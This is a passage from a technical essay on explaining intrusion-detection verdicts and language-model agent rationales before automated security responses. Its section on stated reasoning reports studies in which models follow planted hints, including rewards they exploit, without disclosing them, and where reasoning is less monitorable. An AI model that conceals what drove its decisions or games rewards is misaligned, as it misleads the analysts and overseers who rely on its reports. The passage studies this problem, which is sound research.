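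Now suppose an analyst finds that an administrator scheduled a backup to a new service for 02:00. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, give the form of the ratio that takes extra information c into account:

LR = P(E | attack, c) / P(E | no attack, c)

The pattern appears on 60% of harmless nights with such a backup, so the ratio falls to 0.60 / 0.60 = 1. The model never had the backup schedule, so its explanation is unchanged and just as faithful.

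This calculation assumes that the pattern is no more common when a theft and a backup happen on the same night than when only the backup happens. If the theft and the backup each produced the pattern independently, it would appear on 84% of the nights with both, and the ratio would be 1.4, which is still very weak evidence.

The original 3% was an average over harmless nights of different kinds. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016), which is about evidence in criminal cases, describes how to work out such an average. An investigator lists the innocent explanations, gives each a weight according to how plausible it was beforehand, and averages the probability of the evidence under each. If the investigator has overlooked an innocent explanation, it goes on the list and the weights have to be recalculated. For the workstation, suppose that 4% of harmless nights have a backup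 to a new service and that the pattern appears on 0.625% of the others:

0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.00625 = 0.03

Checking the schedule is therefore useful whether or not it shows a backup. If it shows none, the ratio rises from 20 to 0.60 / 0.00625 = 96.

A ratio calculated from the model's score, rather than by counting cases, describes only the training data. If half the training cases were attacks and the score was an accurate probability on that data, a score of 0.97 would correspond to a ratio of 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) explains that a ratio computed from a model represents the evidence properly only if the ratio is calibrated, which means that a stated ratio of 32 must itself occur 32 times as often in attacks as in harmless cases. A model that was calibrated last month will fail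 this test on the night a company moves all its workstations to a new backup service.

The phrase "weight of evidence" in an explanation tool doesn't show that anyone has done this work either. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use it to explain how strongly each feature supports the class a model predicted. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test whether repeated runs of LIME or SHAP support a claim about which features matter.

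### What an explanation can add

Software computes a post-hoc explanation from the model and the input, so the explanation contains no new observation of the network. Even the altered copies of the input that LIME makes describe transfers that never happened.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a version of this point. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the features and the model's prediction, knows how probable each state of the world is for every combination of them, and always picks the action with the best expected result. Giving this decision-maker an explanation computed from the features and prediction doesn't improve the expected result at all. Anyone who has the inputs could have computed the explanation, so

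P(attack | features, verdict, explanation) = P(attack | features, verdict)

By the same argument, the model's verdict adds no evidence for an ideal decision-maker who already has all the features the model used. If a SOC counts the 0.97 score as one reason to isolate the workstation and "large transfer to an unknown host" as another, it counts the same transfer twice.

Explanations can help real SOCs, which are far from ideal, partly because a score discards detail. Two alerts may both score 0.97, one because of a large transfer at night and the other because the machine contacted a server known to control malware. If 2% of past alerts of the first kind and 70% of the second were real attacks, the explanation lets an analyst tell apart two cases that have the same score. An ideal decision-maker would see this difference in the features, but a person can't read hundreds of features for every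 alert.

An explanation can also help someone use facts that the model never had. For the workstation, it names the new destination, so an analyst knows to look for it in the backup schedule. The entry in the schedule is the new evidence, but the analyst might not have looked for it without the explanation. Guo and colleagues note that a signal with little information can be more useful than an informative one if it leads people to make better use of what they privately know. When the response is automatic, the destination's name is of little use unless the playbook compares it with the schedule before isolating the machine.

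An explanation may also help people do better for reasons unrelated to its content. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that LIME scored as important raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Random highlights contain no information about the review or the model, so perhaps they made people read more carefully. In a second experiment, on whether product reviews were positive, explanations made almost no difference.

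Guo and colleagues' proof also assumes that the decision-maker knows how much weight each verdict deserves, and no SOC knows this for certain. Explanations have probably been most valuable in security so far when they have shown that a detector relies on something unrelated to attacks, because the SOC then knows that the detector's scores deserve less weight.

### Bad reasons in published detectors

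TRUSTEE, the tool that Kumar and Thing used to imitate intrusion detectors with decision trees, comes from Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*. They built it to find out whether a model's high accuracy rests on real signs of an attack or on accidents of the data. It works as follows:

1. The program runs the model on its training data and records the model's answers.
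2. It trains a decision tree on a random sample of those answers, typically 30%.
3. It finds cases where the tree and the model disagree, adds them to the data with the model's answers, and trains another tree. It typically does this 50 times and keeps the tree that best matches the model.
4. It prunes that tree to the few branches that handle the most cases.
5. It repeats the whole process, typically ten times, and picks the tree that agrees most with the others.

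An expert then reads the tree and looks for reasons that make no sense.

One model they examined, nPrintML, detected attacks in the public dataset CIC-IDS-2017 with an F1 score of 0.999 out of 1. This score combines the share of flagged cases that are attacks with the share of attacks that the model flags. The tree showed that nPrintML separated harmless traffic from attacks largely by the "time to live", a number that the sending computer puts in each packet and that each router on the way reduces by one. The dataset's creators had launched the attacks from outside the network and generated the harmless traffic inside it. Most of the attacks also came from a machine running Kali Linux, which starts the number at 64.

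In that dataset, the time to live had a very high likelihood ratio. In an ordinary office, the ratio must be close to 1, because many harmless web servers are also outside the network and run Linux. Jacobs and colleagues tested nPrintML on traffic from a university campus, which they labelled with Suricata, an established intrusion detection system. nPrintML detected none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows and 14% of the port scans, and it misclassified 19% of the flows that had triggered no Suricata alert.

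Removing the bad feature didn't fix the model. Jacobs and colleagues blanked out the time to live and other prominent fields one after another, retraining each time, until only one field of the packet header was left. The F1 score on the original dataset was still 0.990, because the dataset contained so many accidental differences between attacks and harmless traffic that there was always another for the model to use.

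A random forest trained on the same dataset perfectly detected Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read a server's memory by requesting a longer reply than they were entitled to. The tree showed that the size of the largest packet in the server's reply was enough to identify every Heartbleed attack. This is good evidence of an attack, because Heartbleed works by producing an oversized reply. But when Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well, because whoever simulated them had left the connections open, which a real attacker doesn't have to do.

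They then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool and closed each connection once the server had leaked its data. The replies were as large as before, but the random forest missed all 1,000 attacks. The tree's rule about packet size would have caught them, even though the tree had matched the forest's answers almost perfectly on the dataset (a fidelity of 0.99). So the packet size given in the explanation was a sensible reason to suspect an attack, but it wasn't enough to make the forest flag one.

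Jacobs and colleagues could only examine models with public code and data, so they warn that their cases don't represent the whole field. They also point out that finding one such shortcut proves a model is faulty, but a model may still be faulty if none is found.

### Evidence that an attacker can change

Some malware generates long lists of domain names and looks them up one by one until it finds one its operator has registered. Because the operator needs only one name, defenders would have to block them all. Drichel and Meyer (2023), in *False Sense of Security*, studied a neural network that distinguishes these names from harmless ones with 99.9% accuracy, using only the name itself.

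The researchers ran the network on about 1.2 million domain names and computed explanations that scored each character's importance. A program grouped similar explanations, and the researchers read through the groups. They found five biases, involving the length of the name, the number of dots, the prefix "www.", the ending (such as .com), and invalid or local names in the harmless data.

A reason can be real evidence and still be a bad basis for a decision, as the "www." prefix shows. The training data had equal numbers of harmless and malicious names, and 3,382 of the harmless ones began with "www.", compared with 183 of the malicious ones. The prefix is therefore strong evidence that a name is harmless, with a likelihood ratio of 183 / 3,382, or about 0.05. But when Drichel and Meyer added it to 585,907 malicious names that the network had caught, 74% of them passed as harmless.

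Attackers partly control the numerator of the ratio, P(E | attack). Typing "www." takes no effort, so its ratio could change as soon as malware authors learned that it was used as evidence. A thief who wants six gigabytes of data has less freedom, because the data has to leave the network, although the thief can send it slowly or through a familiar service. For each reason in an explanation, a SOC should ask what an attacker would have to give up to avoid it.

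The network was also sometimes right for a bad reason. Drichel and Meyer retrained it without any names from the Mirai malware, some of which end in .tech. The retrained network still flagged the .tech names, largely because of the letters "ch", according to the explanations. Names ending in .ch, the Swiss domain, had been common among the malicious training examples (2,063, against 51 harmless ones), so an automated block on the .tech names would have been correct by luck.

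To remove most of the biases, Drichel and Meyer gave the network only the part of each name that its owner registers, so "mail.example.com" became "example". Accuracy fell from 99.9% to 89.1%, and the share of harmless names it flagged rose from 0.3% to 10.5%. The restricted network did better in a more realistic test on a company's traffic from 17 months later, catching 86% of malicious names and flagging 0.5% of harmless ones. They still conclude that the result for a single lookup isn't enough for a decision, and an analyst at least needs to know which machine looked up which names. They also suggest running the original and restricted networks side by side. If only the restricted one flags a name, somebody may be exploiting a bias.

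### Whether one explanation could have revealed the fault

Both studies found these faults by auditing whole models, with plenty of time and data. A SOC has one explanation and perhaps a minute to decide whether to isolate a workstation. Jacobs and colleagues consider explanations of individual cases, such as those from LIME and SHAP, unsuitable for finding such faults. Drichel and Meyer used such explanations, but they had over a million and looked for patterns among them.

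One explanation might have been enough to expose the flaw in nPrintML, because an analyst who saw that the verdict was based on a packet's time to live would know that this is a poor reason to suspect an attack. The Heartbleed explanation would have reassured the same analyst, because a large reply is a good reason and a single alert doesn't show that the model flags the traffic only if the connection also stays open. The "www." bias made the network miss malicious names, so there would have been no alert and normally no explanation to read. An analyst looking at the .tech names might have wondered why "ch" was highlighted, but would have needed the training data to find out.

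At the moment of action, an explanation can reveal a bad reason only if the model has flagged the case and the reason looks bad by itself. If no person is involved, software has to recognise the bad reason, which it can do only if somebody has specified what to look for. An audit could provide a list of such reasons, and the SOC could, for example, block automatic isolation whenever the explanation ranks time to live first. The list would never be complete, as nPrintML's endless shortcuts show, but it would at least stop the SOC from acting on known faults.

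### Explanations that name programs and files

An analyst can more easily judge whether a reason is evidence if the explanation names something that happened. They can look up "the web server started a command shell" but not "feature 49 contributed 0.31". *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) produces event-based explanations for KAIROS, a detector that represents a computer's activity as a graph. The nodes are programs, files and network connections, and each link is an event, such as one program starting another.

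KAIROS learns to predict the type of each event from what came before, and gives an event a higher suspicion score the worse its prediction was. It raises an alert when suspicious events involving the same programs or files build up over one or more 15-minute periods. PROVEX then takes the highest-scoring events and searches for the links that best account for their scores.

Dhanuka and Rastogi tested PROVEX on a recorded attack from a research exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The explanation listed three main events: the web server nginx started the command shell bash, bash wrote a file to a temporary folder, and bash connected to an outside address. When they deleted the first event from the graph, the anomaly score fell by 78% and the alert disappeared. Deleting an event that PROVEX rated as unimportant lowered the score by 3% at most. ERASER-style removal and retention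 tests also gave good results, but the paper defines its sufficiency score in two opposite ways, and the reported 0.15 is good under only one of them.

Named events also make the likelihood ratio easier to estimate. A SOC can search its own records for how often this web server started a shell on ordinary days. If it never did so on 300 such days, it probably does so on fewer than 1% of them. That rate is the ratio's denominator, and the SOC can estimate the numerator from records of past attacks on web servers.

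KAIROS measures only how unusual an event is, which is roughly the bottom half of the likelihood ratio. Suppose a maintenance program opens an unusual file on one in a thousand harmless nights and one in a thousand attack nights. The event is rare, but its ratio is 1, so it isn't evidence of an attack. Dhanuka and Rastogi found that KAIROS flagged rare but harmless events after the attack, including unusual behavior by a maintenance process. They acknowledge that PROVEX "will faithfully explain even spurious alerts". They reasonably add that an analyst who sees that an alert rests on unusual maintenance may recognise the mistake. An automated response would isolate the machine without that review.

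Speed is another obstacle to using PROVEX before an automated action. Its slowest method takes three to five seconds per event, and a full explanation can take tens of seconds.

Dhanuka and Rastogi want to increase analysts' trust but have very little evidence that PROVEX does so. They ran no formal user study and relied on feedback from peers and their own reading of the results. The dashboard on which analysts would see the explanations is still only a design. All the results come from one computer and one attack. The researchers also already knew what the attacker had done, so the explanation was bound to seem clearer to them than to an analyst who didn't know whether there had been an attack.

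## Explanations written by language models

PROVEX lists suspicious events and leaves the conclusion to the analyst, whereas a rationale written by a language model also includes a conclusion. The rationale may come from a single request to a model or from an agent, which is a language model that can run tools. For the workstation alert, an agent might search the network records, look up the destination and list the programs that ran that night, choosing each search after reading the previous results. It then writes its rationale and either proposes a response or starts one.

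Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* that analysts demand clear reasoning from such systems because they face so many false positives. An investigation can be too slow for an urgent response. Raff and colleagues mention a Cisco study in which agents spent 46 minutes on one fairly simple piece of malware, whereas the whole response at QNET took about two minutes.

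### From an alert to a deployed rule

Ceesay, Sahay and colleagues (2026), in *ACE*, describe a system that goes from alert to response without human approval. They tested it in a laboratory with two virtual machines. One of the simulated attacks was an SQL injection, in which the attacker slips database commands into a web request. ACE handled it as follows:

1. The intrusion detection system Suricata matched the request to a signature and recorded an alert with the addresses, the protocol and details of the request.
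2. ACE looked up the signature's number in a registry of those it had already handled, and continued because this one was new.
3. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, described the suspected activity, the attacker's aim and the possible damage.
4. A search program found the three closest entries in NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use.
5. GPT-4.1 gave each control a confidence score and a brief reason for its relevance.
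6. A program with no language model went back to the original alert, extracted three details of the web request and used fixed templates to turn them into three new Suricata rules.
7. ACE copied the rules to the machine that ran Suricata, and a check confirmed that they had arrived.

ACE keeps the description, the controls and GPT-4.1's reasons as a record of the case, but the rules don't depend on any of them. GPT-4.1's reasons are about which controls the attack relates to, which is a question for compliance staff. ACE deployed the three rules because the alert contained details that fitted the templates. It would have deployed the same rules if GPT-4.1 had described the attack as a harmless test.

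Ceesay and colleagues sensibly designed ACE this way so that a mistake in the model's text can't become a security rule. The design also makes the cause of each rule easy to establish, because anyone can rerun the template. But someone reading the record a month later could easily mistake the model's fluent description for the reason ACE acted.

The templates don't test the strength of the evidence either. Three of the eight simulated attacks led to rules, largely because their alerts contained usable details. A flood of traffic produced no rule, but a port scan produced one based on the source address. Ceesay and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can fake that address and that harmless users may share it. Three tests with legitimate traffic raised no new alerts, but that is far too few to show that the rules are safe. ACE skips any signature already in its registry, so it would not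 write a description or a new rule for a different attacker who triggered the same signature.

### Giving a model the protocol's definitions

*PAIEL* (Kaneko, Okada and colleagues, 2026) is narrower in scope. It explains a single network packet to an analyst and takes no action. Its developers at Panasonic tested it on BACnet, a protocol for building automation, and DNP3, which power companies use. Language models tend to contain little information about the specifications of such protocols, so PAIEL adds the relevant parts to the prompt along with the packet. It finds the definition of the requested operation by looking up the packet's operation code in a database made from the specification, and it searches the documentation for related passages.

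In one example, a BACnet packet writes a record to a file and contains the line "Record Data: 12". Without PAIEL, the model explained that the data was 12 bytes long, but with PAIEL it correctly explained that 12 was the value the packet writes. The wrong explanation sounds just as reasonable to anyone who doesn't know BACnet.

The evaluation results are mixed. One of the researchers, a network expert, rated the explanations of 19 captures from a real building. PAIEL raised their relevance from 3.18 to 3.82 out of 5, but their accuracy was practically the same as without it (4.84 and 4.86). Seven SOC analysts then tried both versions on their own alerts. They wanted to use the tool more with PAIEL (4.29, against 2.57 without it), but rated PAIEL slightly lower for telling normal traffic from abnormal (3.29, against 3.43). With seven people, that last difference means little, but there is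 no sign that PAIEL helps with premise 3.

Kaneko and colleagues also used GPT-4o, another language model, to estimate the share of an explanation's statements that the supplied text supports. This share, which they call "faithfulness", was 0.876 on BACnet and 0.695 on DNP3. Even a perfect score would not establish premise 1, because a statement can agree with the specification without having influenced the model's answer.

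### Plausible, accurate and faithful

A written rationale can have three properties that people easily confuse:

- It is plausible if it sounds right to someone who knows the subject.
- It is accurate if the facts it cites are true.
- It is faithful if it reports what produced the decision.

Plausibility is the least informative property of an explanation written by a language model, because these models write fluently whether or not they have the facts right. *Do LLMs Understand Network Traces?* (2026) warns that a technically convincing explanation of captured traffic may include unsupported claims or contradict the capture.

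A rationale can also be plausible and accurate without being faithful. Suppose the agent's first search returns the workstation's support ticket, where a colleague from the previous shift wrote, "Looks like theft, isolate." The agent recommends isolation and writes, "The workstation sent 6 gigabytes at 02:00 to a destination it had never contacted. This is consistent with data theft." Both facts are true and the conclusion sounds sensible. But when the SOC deletes the colleague's note and runs the agent several times on the same records, the agent recommends checking for a scheduled backup first. The original rationale is unfaithful because it omits the note, which changed the recommendation.

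This matters even if isolation is the right action, because an analyst who reads both the ticket and the rationale will think that a colleague and an agent independently suspected theft, when the agent only followed the colleague. A similar note about a harmless machine would probably get that machine isolated too, with an equally plausible rationale.

### Experiments on stated reasoning

Researchers have run this kind of test on many models, mostly with exam questions instead of security alerts. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who planted misleading clues in the prompt, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The clues changed the models' answers but went unmentioned in their chains of thought, the step-by-step text the models write before answering.

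Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, extended the test to models trained to reason at length and used six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Young also reports that when further training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

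Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. If the answer changed to the hinted one, Young counted the hint as the cause. This happened in 10,276 cases. Young then used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the chain of thought in each case acknowledged relying on the hint. By this measure, 69.7% did, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

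Young also scored the same cases with a word search and used a vote of three models when the search found nothing. The table omits the sixth hint, which only reordered the answers.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
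| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor hint, probably because the word search counts any mention of an expert's opinion, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. The rates also depend on how the experimenter words the hint. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. Neither figure is a safe estimate for a SOC's agent. A SOC should still worry about the hint with the lowest rate by Claude Sonnet 4's count, because an agent that reopens a ticket often finds its own earlier verdict there.

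Analysts may also see only the model's final answer, which often doesn't mention the hint. In a rougher count by keywords, Young found a mention in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young infers that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short answer to an exam question may simply leave out most of the reasoning.

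An agent gets most of its information from tools, and this seems to make the problem worse. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 open-weight models questions such as how to vote on resettling refugees. They also gave the models signs of the user's views, such as emails or browsing history. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. When the answer followed the user's views, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought included an explicit decision to tailor it. For all 15 models, such decisions were less common when the text came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They were also less common with raw material, such as the emails themselves, than with a plain summary.

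Telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the disclosure gap between tool results and user messages on seven models but widened it on four. On some of the seven, this was mainly because disclosure got worse for user messages. The questions were matters of opinion, so the figures may not carry over to intrusion alerts. But a SOC agent mostly reads raw logs through tools, and Gema and colleagues found the least disclosure with that combination. Attackers can also write parts of those logs, such as file names and web requests.

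These tests may be too strict in one respect. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider one answer and find a good argument for it. That argument could then be a true but incomplete account of why the model chose the answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead tested whether explanations help to predict what a model will do. A model classified a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

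NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right in 80% of cases without the explanation and 85% with it, the score is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations improved the predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain some information about how the model decides.

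However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and its explanation cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues' results support using explanations to learn a model's general habits, but a SOC about to isolate one machine can't tell whether the explanation it was given is one of the misleading ones.

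The newest models may be harder to check in this way. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. SOCs also have little independent information to rely on. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about five indicators, including faithfulness. None of the companies discloses all five, and the figures they do publish come mostly from their own private tests.

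### Checking a rationale against the logs

A SOC can check much of a model's explanation without knowing how the model produced it. If every factual sentence must cite a record, the SOC can check whether the record exists, covers the right machine and time, and supports the sentence. The table applies these checks to an invented rationale for isolating the workstation.

| Sentence in the rationale | Cited record | Result |
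|---|---|---|
| "At 02:00 the workstation sent 6 gigabytes to an outside server." | Network record of the transfer | Passes: the machine, time and volume all match |
| "It had never contacted this server before." | Search of past connections | Passes in part: the search covers only the last 30 days |
| "Just before the transfer, a program compressed the finance folder." | Program log, 01:58 | Fails on time: this log uses UTC and the network record uses local time, an hour ahead, so the compression came 58 minutes after the transfer began |
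| "The same program had tried to switch off the antivirus software." | Antivirus log, 01:40 | Fails on machine: the entry comes from a laptop with a similar name |
| "The server is known for receiving stolen data." | Entry in a threat database | Fails on support: the entry names the company that rents out the server and mentions no theft |
| "The user's password was stolen last week." | Login record 48213 | Fails on existence: there is no such record |
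| "Isolation is the right response." | None | No log entry could establish this alone, because it also depends on the cost of isolation |

The checks leave only a large night-time transfer to a server that the workstation hadn't contacted for 30 days, which fits a new backup just as well as a theft. Only the sentences that failed the checks made theft seem much more likely than a backup.

Software can check existence, machine and time by querying the logs, provided it can match clocks and machine names across systems. Support is harder to check. Software can compare numbers with the record if the model has to give each one separately from its prose. But a person or another model has to decide whether a threat report supports "known for receiving stolen data", and models are unreliable judges. In the ACE evaluation, an automatic scoring tool gave the model's text a perfect 1.0 for faithfulness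 but 0.67 for hallucination, which would normally suggest made-up content. Ceesay and colleagues blame the scoring method and rely mainly on fixed checks, such as whether a rule had arrived. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) also prefers a deterministic score for the reliability of model-written diagnoses of Wi-Fi faults.

A language model's explanation can cite log entries accurately and still be wrong if the log is unreliable. An attacker who controls a workstation may be able to delete or forge entries stored there, so records from a separate network sensor deserve more weight.

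### Whether checked citations make faithfulness unnecessary

If the cited facts are true and justify the isolation, what happened inside the model arguably doesn't matter. Mathematicians judge a theorem by its proof, whether the idea came from careful work or a dream. This fits Robbins's view that people should ask for an explanation of the action, not of the process behind it. In the example of the colleague's note, the transfer was large and the destination was new, even though the agent hadn't relied on those facts. A SOC can also check citations itself, whereas it may never see the model's full chain of thought.

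The comparison is flawed because new facts can undermine evidence but not a valid proof, as the scheduled backup undermined the evidence about the workstation's transfer. An agent that had read the backup schedule could cite the transfer's volume, destination and time, omit the schedule, and still pass every check.

Selective citation also makes a pass less informative. After choosing isolation, a model can probably find a few true but suspicious-looking entries for almost any machine. Suppose its rationales pass all the checks in 98% of thefts and 90% of harmless alerts. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.1, so the SOC learns almost nothing from it. A failure is more informative. Its likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.10, or 0.2, so it cuts the odds of a theft to a fifth of their previous value.

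A faithful account of an agent's decision could still leave out the backup if the agent never opened the backup schedule. A better remedy is to require certain searches, such as for scheduled backups, planned maintenance and recent changes by administrators, and to make the rationale cite the results whatever they show. A rationale that omitted a result would then fail the check, and the log of the agent's tool calls would record whether it had run the search. The required searches can cover only the innocent explanations that somebody has thought of, but a search for scheduled backups would have found both the single backup and the move of 300 workstations to a new service.

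With these searches added, checked citations can justify a single isolation even if nobody knows what led to the model's decision. They are less useful for deciding whether to let an agent act unattended on the next thousand alerts, because they don't show that a colleague's note can lead the agent to isolate. The SOC has to remove the note and run the agent again to find that out.

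## Using the explanation to choose and limit the response

Even if somebody really is stealing data from the workstation, the SOC still has to decide what to block, how widely and for how long. With the same verdict, it could drop one connection for an hour or keep the machine off the network until Monday. *xNIDS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that uses the explanation to make this choice. The paper's conference slides illustrate the problem with a score, the label "Malicious" and the question "Block Flow? Host?"

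The choice of response depends on many factors outside the detection model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists criteria from an incident-handling guide by NIST, the US standards institute, including the possible damage, the need to preserve evidence, which services must stay available, and whether the response contains the attack fully or only in part. Another is duration, since an emergency workaround might last four hours and a temporary one two weeks. An explanation of the workstation's score contains none of this information. NIST has since replaced the 2012 edition of its guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), but a SOC still has to weigh these criteria.

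Sometimes the best response to a real attack is to do nothing. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) describes an attack that goes through several steps before the system fails. The defender can intervene during those steps, which sometimes works, or reset the system after a failure. Even with perfect detectors, intervening constantly can be worse in the long run than accepting an occasional failure. The model is deliberately simple, and a journal rejected the 2010 manuscript behind it, but the result is easy to believe for port scans that arrive every day and rarely lead to anything more serious.

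### From a verdict to a firewall rule

Many network detectors score a stream of packets, so the packet that sets off an alert may matter less than the hundreds before it. Kitsune, one of the four detectors that Wei and colleagues tested, computes 115 features over five time windows. Their system, xNIDS, therefore starts by looking for the earlier traffic that mattered:

1. It runs the detector on a number of recent packets. If the score differs from the original by 0.01 or more, xNIDS doubles the number, and otherwise it halves it, with at most ten changes. It then tries removing each machine's packets, and each protocol's, and leaves out those that the score doesn't depend on.
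2. It makes altered copies of the remaining packets, mostly of the recent ones, and runs the detector on them.
3. It fits a weighted sum of the features to the resulting scores, as LIME does, but with the features in groups.
4. It chooses a scope for the response: one flow, one machine or several machines.
5. It applies a whitelist of critical services that no rule may affect, and a blocking strategy that the operator has chosen.
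6. It writes a rule with a target, an action, a priority and a time limit, and translates the rule for a particular firewall.

The groups in step 3 reflect how network data fits together. A TCP port number means nothing unless the packet uses TCP, and a TCP packet has no UDP values. With the settings in the paper, xNIDS chooses the weights β that minimise

(1/2n) Σ (y − g)² + 0.19 Σ √p_q ‖β_q‖ + 0.01 Σ |β_i|

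Here y is the detector's score on each of n altered copies, and g is the score the weighted sum predicts. The second term penalises each group q that has any non-zero weights, where p_q is the number of features in the group and ‖β_q‖ is the overall size of its weights. The third term penalises individual features. If the workstation's transfer used TCP, the fit could discard all the UDP features together.

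In step 4, xNIDS finds the largest number of packets from any one address, with any one protocol, and with any one port. If the protocol or port count is the highest, it assumes that several machines are involved. Otherwise it assumes a single machine and checks the important features. It blocks the whole machine if those features include several protocols or ports, and only the flow if they include one.

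| Scope | Example in the paper | What the rule drops |
|---|---|---|
| One flow | A flood of requests to open TCP connections | Those requests, from one address to one other |
| One machine | A scan that uses several protocols to look for weaknesses | Everything from that machine |
| Several machines | An attack that abuses SSDP, a protocol devices use to find each other | Traffic to port 1900, with exceptions for harmless machines |

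The operator can then override this scope. The passive strategy blocks only flows, the assertive strategy leaves the scope unchanged, and the aggressive strategy blocks whole machines. In the paper's main example, 12 packets came from one address, at most nine of them shared a protocol, and the important features included only TCP. The explanation therefore supported blocking a single flow, but the operator had chosen the aggressive strategy, so xNIDS blocked everything from that address.

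How long a block lasts can depend on the firewall. The example rule for OpenFlow, a system for controlling network switches, expires after ten minutes. xNIDS can't set a time limit in iptables, the Linux firewall, so that version of the rule stays in place until somebody removes it.

### What the rules blocked

The explanations did well on the usual tests. In the deletion test, xNIDS had the lowest (best) score on all four detectors, from 0.316 to 0.430, and LRP came second each time with 0.409 to 0.507. Stability across repeated runs was 0.807 to 0.914 for xNIDS, compared with 0.357 to 0.640 for LIME, SHAP and LEMNA.

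The explanations were also fast enough. Wei and colleagues report that over 90% took less than 600 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 700, according to their slides. Writing the rule took another 25 milliseconds on average. At QNET, Defender took 102 seconds to select isolation, so an explanation like this would have added very little delay.

However, a good explanation wasn't always enough to produce a rule. The detector RNN-IDS had the highest stability score, 0.914, but its dataset doesn't contain enough traffic information for xNIDS to write rules. Wei and colleagues could test the rules only on the data for Kitsune and one other detector. The table shows their average results over five types of attack, before they corrected the detectors' errors.

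| Strategy | Malicious traffic blocked | Benign traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 74.28% | 0.32% |
| Assertive | 95.72% | 1.46% |
| Aggressive | 97.34% | Much of it, but the paper gives no average |

The passive strategy misses more because an infected machine can continue the attack over another protocol. The assertive strategy stops more malicious packets but also more benign ones, and benign traffic is usually far more common. On a network carrying a million benign packets and 10,000 malicious ones, moving from passive to assertive would stop another 2,144 malicious packets and another 11,400 benign ones, or about five benign packets for each malicious one. That may be a good trade if the malicious packets carry stolen data but a poor one if they belong to a port scan.

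These figures cover only the time when the rules were active, so they leave out whatever got through before a rule took effect or after it expired. They also leave out attacks designed to avoid detection. In a preliminary test with 600 disguised samples of three types, between 33% and 53% of each type evaded detection. Wei and colleagues call xNIDS "relatively robust" based on this test, but that seems too favorable.

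### Wrong verdicts that did no harm

Wei and colleagues then tried to reduce the harm from false positives, which they had sorted into three types. "Infected benign" samples are harmless traffic from a machine that is also sending attacks. "Disturbed benign" samples come from clean machines whose traffic has been disrupted, as happens on an unstable network. "Unseen benign" samples are harmless traffic of a kind missing from the detector's training data.

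| Type of error | False positives before | Wrongly blocked before | False positives after | Wrongly blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected benign | 137,583 | 136,425 | 137,583 | 0 |
| Disturbed benign | 45,744 | 44,371 | 16,012 | 15,369 |
| Unseen benign | 35,676 | 35,562 | 1,192 | 1,141 |

In the first row, the detector misclassified as many samples as before, but none of them were blocked. Wei and colleagues had switched to the passive strategy, so the rules stopped the infected machines' floods of TCP connection requests and let their ordinary UDP traffic through. The misclassified samples had made up 63% of all wrongly blocked traffic, and the narrower response let them through without any retraining.

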